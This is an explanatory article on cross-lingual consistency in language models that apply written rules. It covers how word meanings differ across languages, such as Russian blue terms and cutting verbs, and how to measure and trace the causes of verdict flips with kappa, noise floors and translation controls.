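# Do language models apply the same rule the same way in different languages?

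## What does it mean to apply one rule in two languages?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies use these models to hold conversations and to check text against written rules, such as whether a message breaks a content policy or a support worker's reply meets a standard. The same model usually does this work in many languages. Cross-lingual consistency is how often it gives the same verdict on the same content in different languages.

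Suppose an office has four dark blue folders, four light blue and four red, and the instruction is to "put a sticker on every blue folder". Someone who correctly follows the instruction in English puts stickers on eight folders. A translator then puts the instruction into Russian, using *siniy*, the usual word for blue. Russian speakers call light blue *goluboy*, so someone who correctly follows the Russian version puts stickers on only the four dark blue folders.

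*Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007) describes this distinction as obligatory in Russian, which has no single word for everything that English speakers call "blue". English speakers can draw the same line when asked. On a scale of 20 shades from light to dark, they put the border between "light blue" and "dark blue" at 8.6 on average, and Russian speakers put the border between *goluboy* and *siniy* at 8.7. The languages differ in how much one everyday word covers. In *An online color naming experiment in Russian using Munsell color samples* (Paramei, Griber and Mylonas, 2017), 713 Russian speakers named colours on a screen. On a lightness scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), the colours they called *siniy* averaged 34 and those they called *goluboy* averaged 67. English "blue", from an earlier run of the experiment with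 English speakers, fell between them at 47. The paper also reports, from earlier research, that *goluboy* is not a kind of *siniy* in the way that scarlet is a kind of red. The folder example depends on this, because if *goluboy* were a kind of *siniy*, the Russian reader would have to put stickers on the light blue folders too.

The *extension* of a word is the set of things it applies to. On this desk, the extension of "blue" contains eight folders and the extension of *siniy* contains four. A *translation equivalent* is the word that translators normally use for a given word, and *siniy* is the translation equivalent of "blue" although their extensions differ. Words for things other than colours can differ in the same way. Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), who collected word-similarity ratings in 12 languages for *Multi-SimLex*, warn that the overlap in meaning between translation equivalents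 is "sometimes far less than exact".

A thirteenth folder, in shade 9 of the 20, would be a *borderline case* in Russian, meaning one that competent speakers disagree or hesitate about placing under a word. Individual Russian speakers in the colour experiment drew the line between *siniy* and *goluboy* in different places, with a standard deviation of 2.2 shades, so some of them would call this folder *siniy* and others *goluboy*. It would not be borderline in English, because English speakers call all 20 shades blue. The four light blue folders are not borderline in either language, because they are clearly blue and clearly not *siniy*.

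Rules in ordinary words are full of borderline cases. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people disagree with one another, and with their own earlier answers, about whether an elevator is a vehicle. Sometimes more information helps, as when a better lamp reveals the colour of a folder in a dim room. If no possible inquiry would help, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry calls the case an absolute borderline case. Some philosophers hold that a sharp line exists even there, but that speakers cannot know where it is. Either way, no one checking a model's verdict on such a case can mark it right or wrong.

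### Where a model's languages come from

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, the model predicts how passages in a vast body of text continue, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual continuations more probable. Its use of *siniy* therefore depends on the passages in which that word occurred, including any translations that set it beside "blue". In the second stage, people compare answers and mark the ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to make similar answers more likely. Those comparisons are also in particular languages, so a habit such as declining dangerous requests can become stronger in one language than in another.

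Some languages have far more training text than others. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) estimates that large public training collections contain roughly 35 trillion words of English web text, seven times as much as in Russian. Irish and Maltese, both official languages of the European Union, have under two billion words each. Developers can widen the gap when they choose which text to train on. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) reports that English makes up about 40% of the documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but made up about 90% of those used to train Meta's older model Llama 2.

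The number of speakers explains only part of this. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) notes that Quechua has millions of speakers but remains a *low-resource language*, one with little text available for training. People in North America and Europe came online first, so they started adding text to the web earlier. China and India opened public internet access within a year of each other, but *Misgendering and Assuming Gender in Machine Translation when Working with Low-Resource Languages* (2024) cites figures of 420 million users for China and 81 million for India, and suggests that literacy, income and the supply of devices may explain the gap. People also need keyboards and character encodings for a language before they can type it. *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (2023) adds that the size of a language's existing online community predicts its presence on the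 web better than its number of speakers does. Existing sites attract readers, some of whom start to write.

### The rule, the case and the reasoning

Up to three languages can be involved when a model applies a rule. The *rule language* is the language of the instruction. The *case language* is the language used to describe the thing to judge, here a folder. The *reasoning language* is the language in which the model writes its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) uses this last term only for the written reasoning and makes no claim about the computation inside the model.

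A model that reasons in English from the English rule and the description "a light blue folder" should answer "sticker". If we translate only the rule into Russian, using *siniy* for "blue", the right answer becomes "no sticker".

If we translate only the case, the folder becomes *golubaya papka*, a *goluboy* folder. The English rule still applies, and *goluboy* things are blue, so the folder should get its sticker.

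If only the reasoning is in Russian, the right answer again stays the same, but the model can miss it in a new way. It may restate the rule with *siniy*, observe that the folder is *goluboy*, and conclude that the folder needs no sticker. Each step after the restatement is valid in Russian, but the conclusion is wrong because the restatement changed the rule.

| Rule language | Case language | Reasoning language | Right verdict on a light blue folder |
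|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | English | Sticker |
| Russian | English | English | No sticker |
| English | Russian | English | Sticker |
| English | English | Russian | Sticker |

The table assumes that the description keeps the detail the rule needs. If someone describes the folder in English as just "a blue folder", a reader cannot apply the Russian rule, since the folder might be *siniy* or *goluboy*.

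Experiments can vary these languages one at a time. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, gave models the same support dialogues with the grading criteria in Korean or in English, which changes the rule language but not the case. Changing only one language can be difficult, however. *ALARB* (2025), which tests legal reasoning on Arabic court cases, includes a trial in which models reasoned in English. One of them, Gemma-3-12B, produced many more fully correct verdicts, but the cases in that trial were partly translated, so the case language may also have contributed to the gain.

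### Why a verdict changes

If a model gives one verdict in English and another in Russian, one possible cause is a *lexical difference*, which means that a word and its translation don't cover exactly the same things. The light blue folders are an example. Even a perfect reader of both languages would give different verdicts on them in English and Russian.

A *training-data effect* comes from how much text, or what text, a model was trained on in each language. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on sensitive requests with and without an opening reference to a supreme court. Across five topics, adding the reference raised the refusals of one model, Apertus, from 8 to 125 in French but only from 10 to 19 in German. Differences between French and German words seem unlikely to explain such a gap, and the paper attributes it to refusal behaviour that is uneven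 across the training languages. The amount of text alone is also an unlikely explanation, because both languages have plenty. Scarce text does not always mean poor performance either. In *Language Equality has a Price*, scores on a set of dialogue games rose with the amount of web text for the open-weight models (those that anyone can download) but showed no such link for the two commercial ones.

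The third possibility is a *translation error*. A translator who drops "every" from the folder instruction has changed the rule, whether or not the two languages' words for blue match. Han and Kim found that suggestions phrased as statements sometimes became questions when they translated their experiment's dialogues from English into Korean. One of their criteria was whether the helper asks about the client's situation before giving advice, so even this small change could change a verdict.

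*Siniy* could be called a translation error, since a careful translator would have written "every *siniy* or *goluboy* folder". That objection is fair for this instruction, and the longer wording fixes the problem. But the translator has to notice the problem first, and a dictionary that pairs "blue" with *siniy* won't reveal it. A long document could contain many words with similar gaps. The best wording may also be unclear. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that any language allows indefinitely many rival translations, all equally adequate. Whether a difference in vocabulary between two languages leads to an error depends on how the translator handles it.

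Lastly, a verdict may change through *ordinary instability*. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs. A harmless rewording can also change the verdict. Han and Kim sent identical requests three times and measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level). Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.97 across their six main models. For the least stable model, some verdicts would differ between Korean and English even if language had no effect.

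A count of changed verdicts mixes all of these together. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) tested judge models, which are language models that grade or compare texts, and found that their preferences changed in 10.7% to 14.4% of cases when the material switched from English to another language. A general preference for English cannot fully explain these changes, because when the judges compared an English text with its Chinese equivalent and did not call a tie, every judge chose the Chinese more often. Finding the cause takes further tests, such as repeating the same prompt within one language.

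Causes can also combine, and sometimes they cancel out. A model might treat *siniy* as a synonym of "blue" because it was trained on far more English than Russian. It would then put stickers on all eight folders under the Russian rule, as it does under the English one. Its verdicts would agree across the two languages, but its Russian verdicts on the light blue folders would be wrong.

So a verdict can change between languages without being a mistake, or stay the same and still be wrong. Han and Kim rely on the principle that if two rules mean the same thing and a model gives them different verdicts on the same case, at least one verdict is wrong. This holds when the rules do mean the same thing and the case has a right answer. "Every blue folder" and its Russian version don't mean the same thing. An absolute borderline case may have no right answer, though two people with identical folders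 could still reasonably complain if only one received a sticker.

This matters in practice when a developer writes a *specification*, a document stating how a model should behave. Developers usually write one in a single language, which need not be English. Services that operate in another language usually write their grading criteria in it, according to Han and Kim, because the staff who maintain the criteria read that language. But a model's users may write in many languages, and Li and colleagues point out that most people who use language models do so in languages other than English. When a Russian speaker asks about a *golubaya papka* (light blue folder), the model may apply an English rule about blue folders. If the developer also publishes a Russian translation that says *siniy* (dark blue), the same person can read the rule, apply it correctly and expect the opposite answer. The developer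 then has to decide which reading the model should follow.

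## How much do human languages differ in what their words cover?

Research in *semantic typology*, the branch of linguistics that compares how languages divide the world into words, suggests that mismatches like the one with "blue" are common. A developer therefore probably can't fix each translation by correcting only a few words. Vulić and colleagues, drawing on the linguist Nicholas Evans, list three ways in which vocabularies differ.

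One way languages differ is in how many categories they divide the same things into. English speakers call both a father's brother and a mother's brother "uncle". *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues, 2022) lists three words in Northern Sami: *eahki* for a father's elder brother, *čeahci* for a father's younger brother and *eanu* for a mother's brother.

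Languages also differ in where they draw the boundary between two categories. Sranan, a Caribbean creole, has the verbs *koti* and *broko*, which come from English "cut" and "break". English speakers say "break" when someone pulls a thread apart by hand, but Sranan speakers say *koti*. Majid, Bowerman and colleagues (2007) explain in *The semantic categories of cutting and breaking events* that Sranan speakers use *koti* for a clean separation, whether or not anyone used a blade.

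Languages also group things by different features. English speakers divide siblings by sex, into brothers and sisters. Javanese has one word for an elder brother, one for an elder sister and one for a younger sibling of either sex. *Symmetry in category systems across languages* (Kemp, 2026) examined 1,172 systems of sibling words and found that systems of three words are less common than systems of two or four. Kemp argues that people favour symmetrical systems because they are easier to learn and remember. The Javanese system is not symmetrical, since it marks sex only for elder siblings.

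### Colour words

Researchers argued for decades about whether the world's languages divide colours in similar ways. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that every language draws its basic colour words from a single set of 11 categories. Their evidence came from 20 languages, most of them written languages of industrial societies. They tested only one speaker for most of the languages, and every speaker also knew English. Critics pointed to languages such as Berinmo, in Papua New Guinea, where the boundaries between colour words do not match the English ones. Berinmo and English speakers were also each better at telling remembered colours apart when the colours lay on either side of a boundary in their own language. Some researchers concluded that colour categories are largely arbitrary conventions.

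Researchers for the World Color Survey showed 330 coloured chips to speakers of 110 unwritten languages, about 24 people per language, and asked them to name the colour of each one. Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, used the answers to test whether colour words in different languages centre on the same colours. For each word, they found the average position of the chips that speakers gave that name, in a colour space where distance reflects how different two colours look. They then measured the distance from each word's average position to the nearest one in every other language and added up these distances, so a small total means that the words cluster.

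To estimate the total expected by chance, the researchers made 1,000 artificial versions of the data, each time rotating every language's words around the colour wheel by its own random amount. This kept the spacing of the words within each language but removed any match between languages. The real total was lower than all 1,000 artificial ones. The clusters also tended to lie near the colours that English speakers name. The researchers found the centre of each colour word for each speaker. On average, 153 of these centres fell on each chip at the middle of an English colour word, compared with 61 on each of the other chips.

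This is good evidence that colour words are not arbitrary, but it concerns the middle of each word's range. Two words can centre on the same chip while one covers far more chips than the other, and Kay and Regier accept that boundaries vary significantly. Kay and Maffi, in *Green and Blue*, classify 120 languages by how speakers name these two colours. Only 30 have separate words for green and blue, while 68 have one word for both and 15 have one word for green, blue and black. If someone translates "put a sticker on every blue folder" into one of those 68 languages using its usual word for blue, the instruction covers green folders too.

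### Actions and household objects

Majid and colleagues asked the same kind of question about verbs. Researchers showed 61 short videos to speakers of 28 languages, about three people per language, and asked them to describe what happened. Most of the videos showed something coming apart, as when a person sliced a carrot, tore a cloth or smashed a plate with a hammer. For every pair of videos, Majid and colleagues recorded which languages had at least one speaker who used the same verb for both. They then used a statistical method that places two videos close together if speakers of many languages described them with the same verb.

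The most important difference between the videos was how well a viewer could predict where the object would separate. A carrot separates exactly where the knife goes, but a plate under a hammer can break anywhere. Speakers of all 28 languages used different verbs for these two extremes. They disagreed about the events in between. English speakers often described chopping a branch with an axe as "cutting", which groups it with other uses of a blade. German speakers usually chose *schlagen*, which groups it with other sharp blows, including those from a hammer. The Sranan boundary falls in this middle region too:

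| Event | English verb | Sranan verb |
|---|---|---|
| Slicing a carrot with a knife | cut | *koti* |
| Breaking a thread by hand | break | *koti* |
| Smashing a flower pot with a hammer | break | *broko* |

Speakers of Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, used three verbs to describe all the cutting and breaking videos, while speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, used more than fifty. Some groupings were also unusual. For example, the Yélî Dnye verb for tearing cloth also applied to some of the carrot-cutting videos, because it refers to separating something along its grain. But the languages grouped the videos in similar ways overall. The correlations between each language's pattern and the pattern for all 28 languages averaged 0.83, 0.79 and 0.62 on the three main dimensions, where 1 would be a perfect match. The sample may exaggerate the similarity somewhat, since seven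 of the languages are Indo-European.

People who name things differently do not necessarily see them differently. In a 1999 study by Barbara Malt and colleagues, speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese differed more in how they named household containers than in how similar they judged the containers to be. English speakers distinguish a chair, which seats one person, from a sofa, which seats several, whereas Chinese speakers use *yizi* for hard, unupholstered seats. A Chinese speaker can still see that a padded armchair seats one person, and can follow an English rule about chairs once somebody explains what "chair" covers. The difficulty arises when the rule is given using only the word *yizi*, without that explanation.

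### Comparing whole vocabularies

Experiments with chips and videos cover a small part of a vocabulary, so researchers have compared many more words using large collections of text, assuming that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) used one such method, which Karidi, Grossman and Abend (2024) describe in *Locally Measuring Cross-lingual Lexical Alignment*. To compare the English word "rise" with its Finnish equivalent, a program finds the English words whose use is most like that of "rise" and translates them into Finnish. It then checks whether the translations' relative closeness to the Finnish word matches the original words' relative closeness to "rise". It repeats the process starting from Finnish and averages the two results.

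In *The Typology of Polysemy*, Rabinovich, Xu and Stevenson (2020) placed words from 35 languages in one shared mathematical space and measured how tightly the translations of each concept clustered. Out of a maximum score of 1, "daughter" scored 0.77 and "edge" scored 0.57. Among groups of words, numerals aligned best, at 0.70, followed by colours at 0.68, body parts at 0.64, words for spatial relations at 0.62 and containers at 0.61. So colour words, the standard example of how languages differ, aligned better than words for household containers. Concepts tended to align less well if people mention them less often or if their words have many other meanings.

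These scores describe how people use words in text, which is only indirect evidence of what the words apply to. *Siniy* and "blue" could appear in very similar sentences about skies, seas and clothes, and so score highly, even though only "blue" covers the light blue folders. Karidi and colleagues tested several methods against a database of family words that some languages lack. Methods that give each word a single fixed representation did not match the database, and in preliminary tests neither did methods that use a shared space. Only newer methods, which represent a word differently in each sentence, matched it substantially. The ranking of domains is therefore weak evidence about any particular word. A better check would use people's judgements of how closely translation equivalents match, but Karidi and colleagues note a lack of such data.

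### Words that rules use

Some of the words in these studies appear in real rules. Suppose a company forbids managers to hire their brothers. Japanese has separate words for elder and younger brothers, so a translator has to choose one or use both. Khishigsuren and colleagues found in 2022 that leading translation systems turned "My brother is younger than me" into a Japanese sentence meaning "My elder brother is younger than me". That sentence contradicts itself, so readers can spot the error. If a system chose the same word in the hiring rule, the translation would make sense but would allow managers to hire their younger brothers.

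"Cousin" is even harder to translate because many languages have no single equivalent. They use several narrower words, up to 16, that distinguish male from female cousins, elder from younger, or the mother's side from the father's. A translator would have to list all of these words or describe the relationship.

Verbs can cause the same problem. If a parcel carries the instruction "Do not cut the thread", a person who snaps the thread by hand has not violated the English instruction, read literally. The same instruction in Sranan, with the verb *koti*, would forbid this because *koti* also covers snapping a thread by hand.

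Many important rules depend on abstract words, such as "lie", "harm", "privacy" and "consent". There is some reason to expect these to match less well across languages than words for things we can see or touch. *A Crosslingual Investigation of Conceptualization in 1335 Languages* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) compared translations of the Bible, in which each numbered verse should mean roughly the same thing in every language. For an English word such as "hair", a program searched for the word that occurs in the same verses in another language, which in Yoruba is *irun*. It then searched in the other direction and found that the verses containing *irun* correspond to English verses about both hair and wool, so *irun* covers more than "hair" does.

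The study covered 83 concepts, including abstract ones such as faith. Concrete concepts were more likely than abstract ones to have a one-to-one match, but even they often lacked one. "Bird", for example, had a one-to-one match in 687 of 1,331 languages. In 579 others, the corresponding word also appeared in verses about closely related things, such as doves or flying.

By this reasoning, "consent" should be riskier to translate than "weapon", although "weapon" is also difficult, because a kitchen knife may count as a weapon only when somebody intends to use it as one. The Bible comparison is a rough guide at best. It reflects the choices of translators working on one religious text, and for most languages the program had only the New Testament, about 7,900 verses. Even if a translator uses the ordinary word for "harm" in every verse where English has "harm", modern speakers might not apply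 that word to an insult or a financial loss.

The experiments on colours and on cutting did not include "lie" or "consent", so they don't show what speakers of different languages count as either. To find out, researchers would have to ask people about particular cases, as they did with the colour chips and the videos of cutting. All three kinds of difference are possible. A language might have several everyday words for lies of different seriousness, as English has "lie" and "fib". Speakers of one language might count a true but misleading statement as a lie when speakers of another do not. Or a language's nearest equivalent of "lie" might cover any false statement, including an honest mistake.

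Words for lying are harder to compare across languages than words for colours. Researchers can show every participant the same colour chip or silent video without translating anything. But whether somebody lied depends on what they said and believed, so researchers must describe the case in words and translate the description. If Spanish and English speakers then give different answers, the cause may be a difference between the descriptions rather than between the words being tested.

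A rule can also define its terms. A policy might state that "harm" includes financial loss, so that readers don't have to rely on what the everyday word covers. This helps a great deal, but the definition also uses ordinary words, and a translator has to find equivalents for those.

### Agreement and disagreement among speakers

Translating a rule should not change how it applies to most typical cases. Speakers of all 28 languages distinguished slicing a carrot from smashing a plate, and colour words from unrelated languages cluster around similar colours. Languages differ mainly on less typical cases, such as the snapped thread. But a case between two typical ones may still be clear to the people judging it, as the light blue folders are to English and Russian speakers, so they may not think to ask what the rule means.

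Speakers of the same language can also disagree among themselves. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, asked members of the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania, to name coloured tiles. Many tiles received no name, and participants agreed little on the word for most tiles. *World Color Survey color naming reveals universal motifs and their within-language diversity* sorted 2,367 of the survey's participants by how each person named colours, and found three to six broad naming systems. These systems recur in unrelated languages around the world, and speakers of one language do not all use the same one.

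Agreement also depends on the shade. In *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026) asked 92 people at a university in Kazakhstan to name 18 shades of red, yellow and green. For the most vivid shades, 74% of answers fell into the expected category, compared with 25% for the dullest. People often called a dull yellow brown, grey or beige. The researchers combined answers given in Kazakh, Russian and English, so some of the variety may come from differences between the languages. But 71% of the answers were in Russian, so much of it probably comes from people answering in the same language.

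This makes some comparisons between languages hard to interpret. Majid and colleagues had about three speakers per language and treated two videos as sharing a verb if even one speaker had used it for both. Their results show that a Sranan speaker can use *koti* for a snapped thread, but not what proportion would. If nearly all of them would, and nearly all English speakers would say "break", translating the parcel's instruction changes what it forbids. If each group is split, two Sranan speakers could disagree about the thread as easily as a Sranan speaker and an English speaker.

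## How is a difference measured and traced to its cause?

Suppose a company forbids customers to insult one another on its website, and a model checks 100 messages against this rule. It does so once with the rule and the messages in English, and once with both in Chinese. These are invented results:

| | Violation in Chinese | No violation in Chinese | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation in English | 22 | 8 | 30 |
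| No violation in English | 4 | 66 | 70 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

*Agreement* is the share of cases that get the same verdict in both languages, here (22 + 66) / 100, or 88%. The *flip rate* is the share whose verdict changes, here (8 + 4) / 100, or 12%. Comparing only the totals would hide most of the flips. The model finds 30 violations in English and 26 in Chinese, a difference of four, because it finds eight cases to be violations only in English and four only in Chinese.

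Some agreement would occur by chance. If the model picked its 30 English violations and 26 Chinese violations at random, it would on average call 7.8% of the messages violations both times (0.30 × 0.26) and 51.8% acceptable both times (0.70 × 0.74). The expected agreement is therefore 59.6%. *Cohen's kappa* compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

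kappa = (0.88 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596) ≈ 0.70

Kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which dogs were fit to breed. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%. But they passed nearly every dog, so the agreement expected by chance was 86% and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers altered the data to make the two verdicts about equally common but kept the 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

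Violations of a rule are often rare, so kappa can be low even when the flip rate is low too. It therefore helps to report agreement on each verdict separately. Agreement on violations is twice the number of shared violations divided by the sum of the two languages' totals, or 44/56 = 79% in the example. For acceptable messages, it is 132/144 = 92%. For the dogs, agreement was 94% on passes and 22% on failures.

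With more than two languages, researchers often use *Fleiss' kappa*, which has the same formula but calculates both quantities from all the languages together. Observed agreement is the share of language pairs that agree on a case, averaged over all cases. Expected agreement is the sum of the squared shares of each verdict. Suppose the company adds Russian, and 84 messages get the same verdict in all three languages. For each of the other 16, only one of the three pairs agrees, so observed agreement is (84 + 16/3) / 100, or 89.33%. If 28% of all 300 verdicts are violations, expected agreement is 0.28² + 0.72², or 59.68%, and Fleiss' kappa is about 0.74. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had the highest kappa for yes-or-no verdicts, at 0.54.

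All these measures depend on reading the verdicts correctly. If someone asks "Isn't this an insult?" in Japanese, a speaker who thinks it is not an insult may answer *hai*, "yes". A program that counts every "yes" as a violation would record a flip even though the judgment had not changed. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight models about moral stories in six languages and classified many of the replies both by the opening "yes" or "no" and by the whole sentence. The two classifications differed for 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones.

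Plain questions also bias the answers. In the same experiment, models leaned towards "no" in every language. On average, they were about 22 percentage points less likely to judge an act wrong when asked whether it was wrong than when asked whether it was right. A researcher can ask both questions and average the results.

### The noise floor

The company needs to know how many verdicts would flip even if the language stayed the same. Suppose 5 of the 100 verdicts flip when it sends the same English prompt again, and 9 flip when it rewords the English rule and messages without changing their meaning. These figures are two versions of the *noise floor*, the flip rate within one language.

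The main comparison for the 12 flips between English and Chinese is the 9 flips from rewording, because a translation changes the wording too. The difference of three cases is too small to mean much in a sample of 100, since its standard error would be about 4.3 cases if the two counts were independent. With 1,000 cases and the same rates, the difference would be 30 cases and the standard error about 14, which would be fairly good evidence that translation adds flips beyond those from rewording.

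The 12 flips therefore do not establish whether language matters. The company also cannot subtract 9 from 12 and conclude that language caused exactly three flips, because some messages may be close calls that flip whenever anything changes, while others may reliably get one verdict in English and the opposite verdict in Chinese. To tell these apart, the company has to run each message several times in each language. If a message is judged a violation in all ten English runs and in none of the ten Chinese runs, there is a real difference between the two prompts. Six violations in English and four in Chinese would be very little evidence of one.

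*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) calculates an item's flip rate as the share of pairs of runs that give different verdicts. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so if seven runs find a violation and three do not, 21 pairs differ and the flip rate is 47%. Ayyagari sent each prompt ten times to each of four judge models, with the setting that controls random word choice at zero. The models' average flip rates still ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. The main judge's average was about 5% across all items, but about 40% among items whose verdict changed at least once.

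Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. Two are clearly too few, because the noise floor (how much repeat runs of the same system differ) varies. When *Exact on Paper* (2026) compared three runs of one system, one pair differed on 25 answers and another on 62.

The rewording floor depends on how much the wording changes. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) tested ten models for stereotypes in eight languages and built a floor by translating the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. German gave the lowest floor because it often returned the original sentence, and Japanese gave the highest. Larger changes to a prompt can have a large effect. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages, and measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its own arguments for and against. Of the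 variance in these positions, 88% remained within each combination of model, language and topic. Most of this came from differences among the prompts, which varied in genre and focus as well as wording. Turning off random word choice left that share unchanged.

The floor may also differ between languages, so the company should repeat and reword the Chinese prompt as well. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, swapping the order of two answers changed the judges' preference in 12.1% of cases in English and 14.9% in Chinese.

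Repeated runs can also show whether a model leans towards a different answer in another language or is just less sure of the same one. If it is less sure, the most common answers in the two languages should match. If it leans towards a different answer, more runs will only make the disagreement clearer. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, tried this with ten runs per question on two sets of factual questions. They estimate that 90% to 95% of the questions fit the pattern of being less sure of the same answer. Those questions have known answers, however, and a rule that means something different in each language would make the model lean towards different answers.

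Setting a model's temperature to zero, which turns off random word choice, is a poor substitute for repeated runs. For example, the organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded in 1992. When asked for the year, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1986 every time at temperature zero. At the default temperature, its answers varied but averaged 1991.7.

### Consistent verdicts can be wrong

A model that never found a violation would have 100% agreement between English and Chinese, however many insults the messages contained. (Fleiss' kappa would be undefined, because the agreement expected by chance would also be 100%.) *When Languages Disagree* (2026) therefore reports accuracy alongside kappa. Its unmodified judge model had 74% accuracy and a kappa of 0.24 on one dataset, but 56% accuracy and a kappa of 0.55 on another. The datasets differ in other ways too, but a higher kappa doesn't always mean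 more accurate answers.

*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out that a model that is always right is also always consistent, so an improvement in consistency may only reflect an improvement in accuracy. The paper separates the two by sorting pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is correct, and comparing consistency within each group.

This method works for open questions, where two wrong answers can differ, but not for a yes-or-no rule with the same right verdict in both languages, because two wrong verdicts always match. Under such a rule, each of the company's 12 flips contains exactly one mistake, and any number of the 88 matching pairs could be wrong in both languages. If the right verdict differs between the languages, as with the light blue folders, a flip may contain no mistake. The company therefore has to check the verdicts in each language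 against the judgments of people who speak it.

### Controls for translation

Testing a rule in another language requires translating it, so a poor translation can look like an effect of the language. Testing more models does not solve this if they are all given the same translation. Amayuelas and colleagues found that each model's pattern across languages and topics resembled the average pattern of the other ten, with a correlation of 0.61. They acknowledge that this could come from the languages or from the shared translated phrases.

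A common check is *back-translation*, in which a second person translates the text back into the original language and a reviewer compares the result with the original. It can miss the kind of gap that matters here, where a translated word has a narrower meaning than the original. Walde and Völlm (2023), in *The TRAPD approach as a method for questionnaire translation*, give an example from a European survey that asked about childcare and long-term care. A translator rendered "care services" as *Pflegedienste*, which in German covers care for ill or elderly people but not childcare. The back-translation was "care services", so the comparison showed no problem. Similarly, one translator could turn "blue" into the Russian *siniy* and another could turn it back into "blue".

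A bilingual reviewer who reads both versions side by side has a better chance of noticing that the translation changed the rule. An even better test is to have bilingual people apply both versions to the same cases. For example, if the rule says which folders get a sticker, and they choose different folders under the English and Russian versions, the translation has changed the rule. In *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, Brislin (1970) had 94 bilinguals translate or back-translate essays in ten languages, and concluded that researchers can demonstrate equivalence by studying how people respond to the two versions.

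A second, independent translation helps show whether the first translator's choices caused the change. *A checklist for translating and adapting questionnaires (CTAQ) in healthcare research* recommends at least two translators who are native speakers of the target language, and a glossary of key terms. Walde and Völlm use a more thorough process in which translators work separately and then meet to compare versions, someone who did not translate helps settle disputes, and the intended readers test the result. They used four translators for a questionnaire on restrictions in secure psychiatric hospitals, and interviews with patients still showed that it needed changes.

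A questionnaire needs one final version, but an experiment can keep both translations and test the model on each. If a flip occurs with only one of them, the cause is probably that translator's wording. If both translators independently chose *siniy* because it is the ordinary word, the cause is more likely a difference in vocabulary between the languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compared how well models predicted English text and two independent German translations of it. On several common measures, the choice of translation changed which language scored better. Rankings were also unstable with 100 sentences or fewer, and settled at around 500.

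Amayuelas and colleagues had only one translation, so they estimated the effect of word choice by swapping synonyms within each language. This moved their score by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. Changing the language therefore seems to matter more than swapping a typical synonym, but a new translation could change several words at once.

Researchers can also repeat an analysis using only the most faithful translations. Kumar's models favoured stereotypes less in the other seven languages than in English, and the drop beyond the effect of rewording was 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was 0.018 among translations that a model judged fully faithful, so obvious translation errors explain little of it. English scores and their translated counterparts had a correlation of only 0.23 across all seven languages. This was not simply because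 scores were less reliable in other languages, since the old and new scores had a correlation of 0.84 when another model reworded the Hindi items in Hindi. Kumar could not tell whether the models held different associations in each language or the translations changed what the items conveyed.

Speakers of each language can write their own cases. This avoids unnatural phrasing and brings in situations an English author might not think of. But the two sets of cases may differ in difficulty, so equal scores do not mean equal performance. One solution is to write half the cases in each language and translate each half into the other language. If the model's answers flip only in translated cases, translation is the likely cause.

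### What each cause predicts

A lexical difference comes from the words of the rule. Translating the rule should therefore produce the difference, and translating only the case should not remove it, provided that the case description keeps the necessary detail. The difference should affect only cases that one word covers and its translation does not. These are usually borderline cases for one of the words, such as the light blue folders and the snapped thread, and verdicts on typical cases should stay the same.

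If one word covers everything the other does and more, the flips should also go in one direction. McNemar's test checks whether a split such as the company's eight and four is more uneven than chance would produce. Twelve tosses of a fair coin give a split at least this uneven about 39% of the time, so the example is little evidence of a direction.

If the model is using the words correctly, native speakers of each language should give the same verdicts as the model does in that language. The difference between languages should also disappear when the rule defines the word in a way that settles the case, for example by saying that light blue counts as blue.

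If the cause is a shortage of training text, the model may misunderstand the rule, the case or both. Mistakes should then appear when either is in the poorly learned language, and they can affect easy cases as well as difficult ones. They should be worst in low-resource languages and shrink in stronger models, especially those trained on more text in the language. The model's answers should also differ from native speakers' judgments. One study listed in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found significantly lower agreement between models and people in Bengali and Odia. That fits the prediction, although translations into such languages may also be worse.

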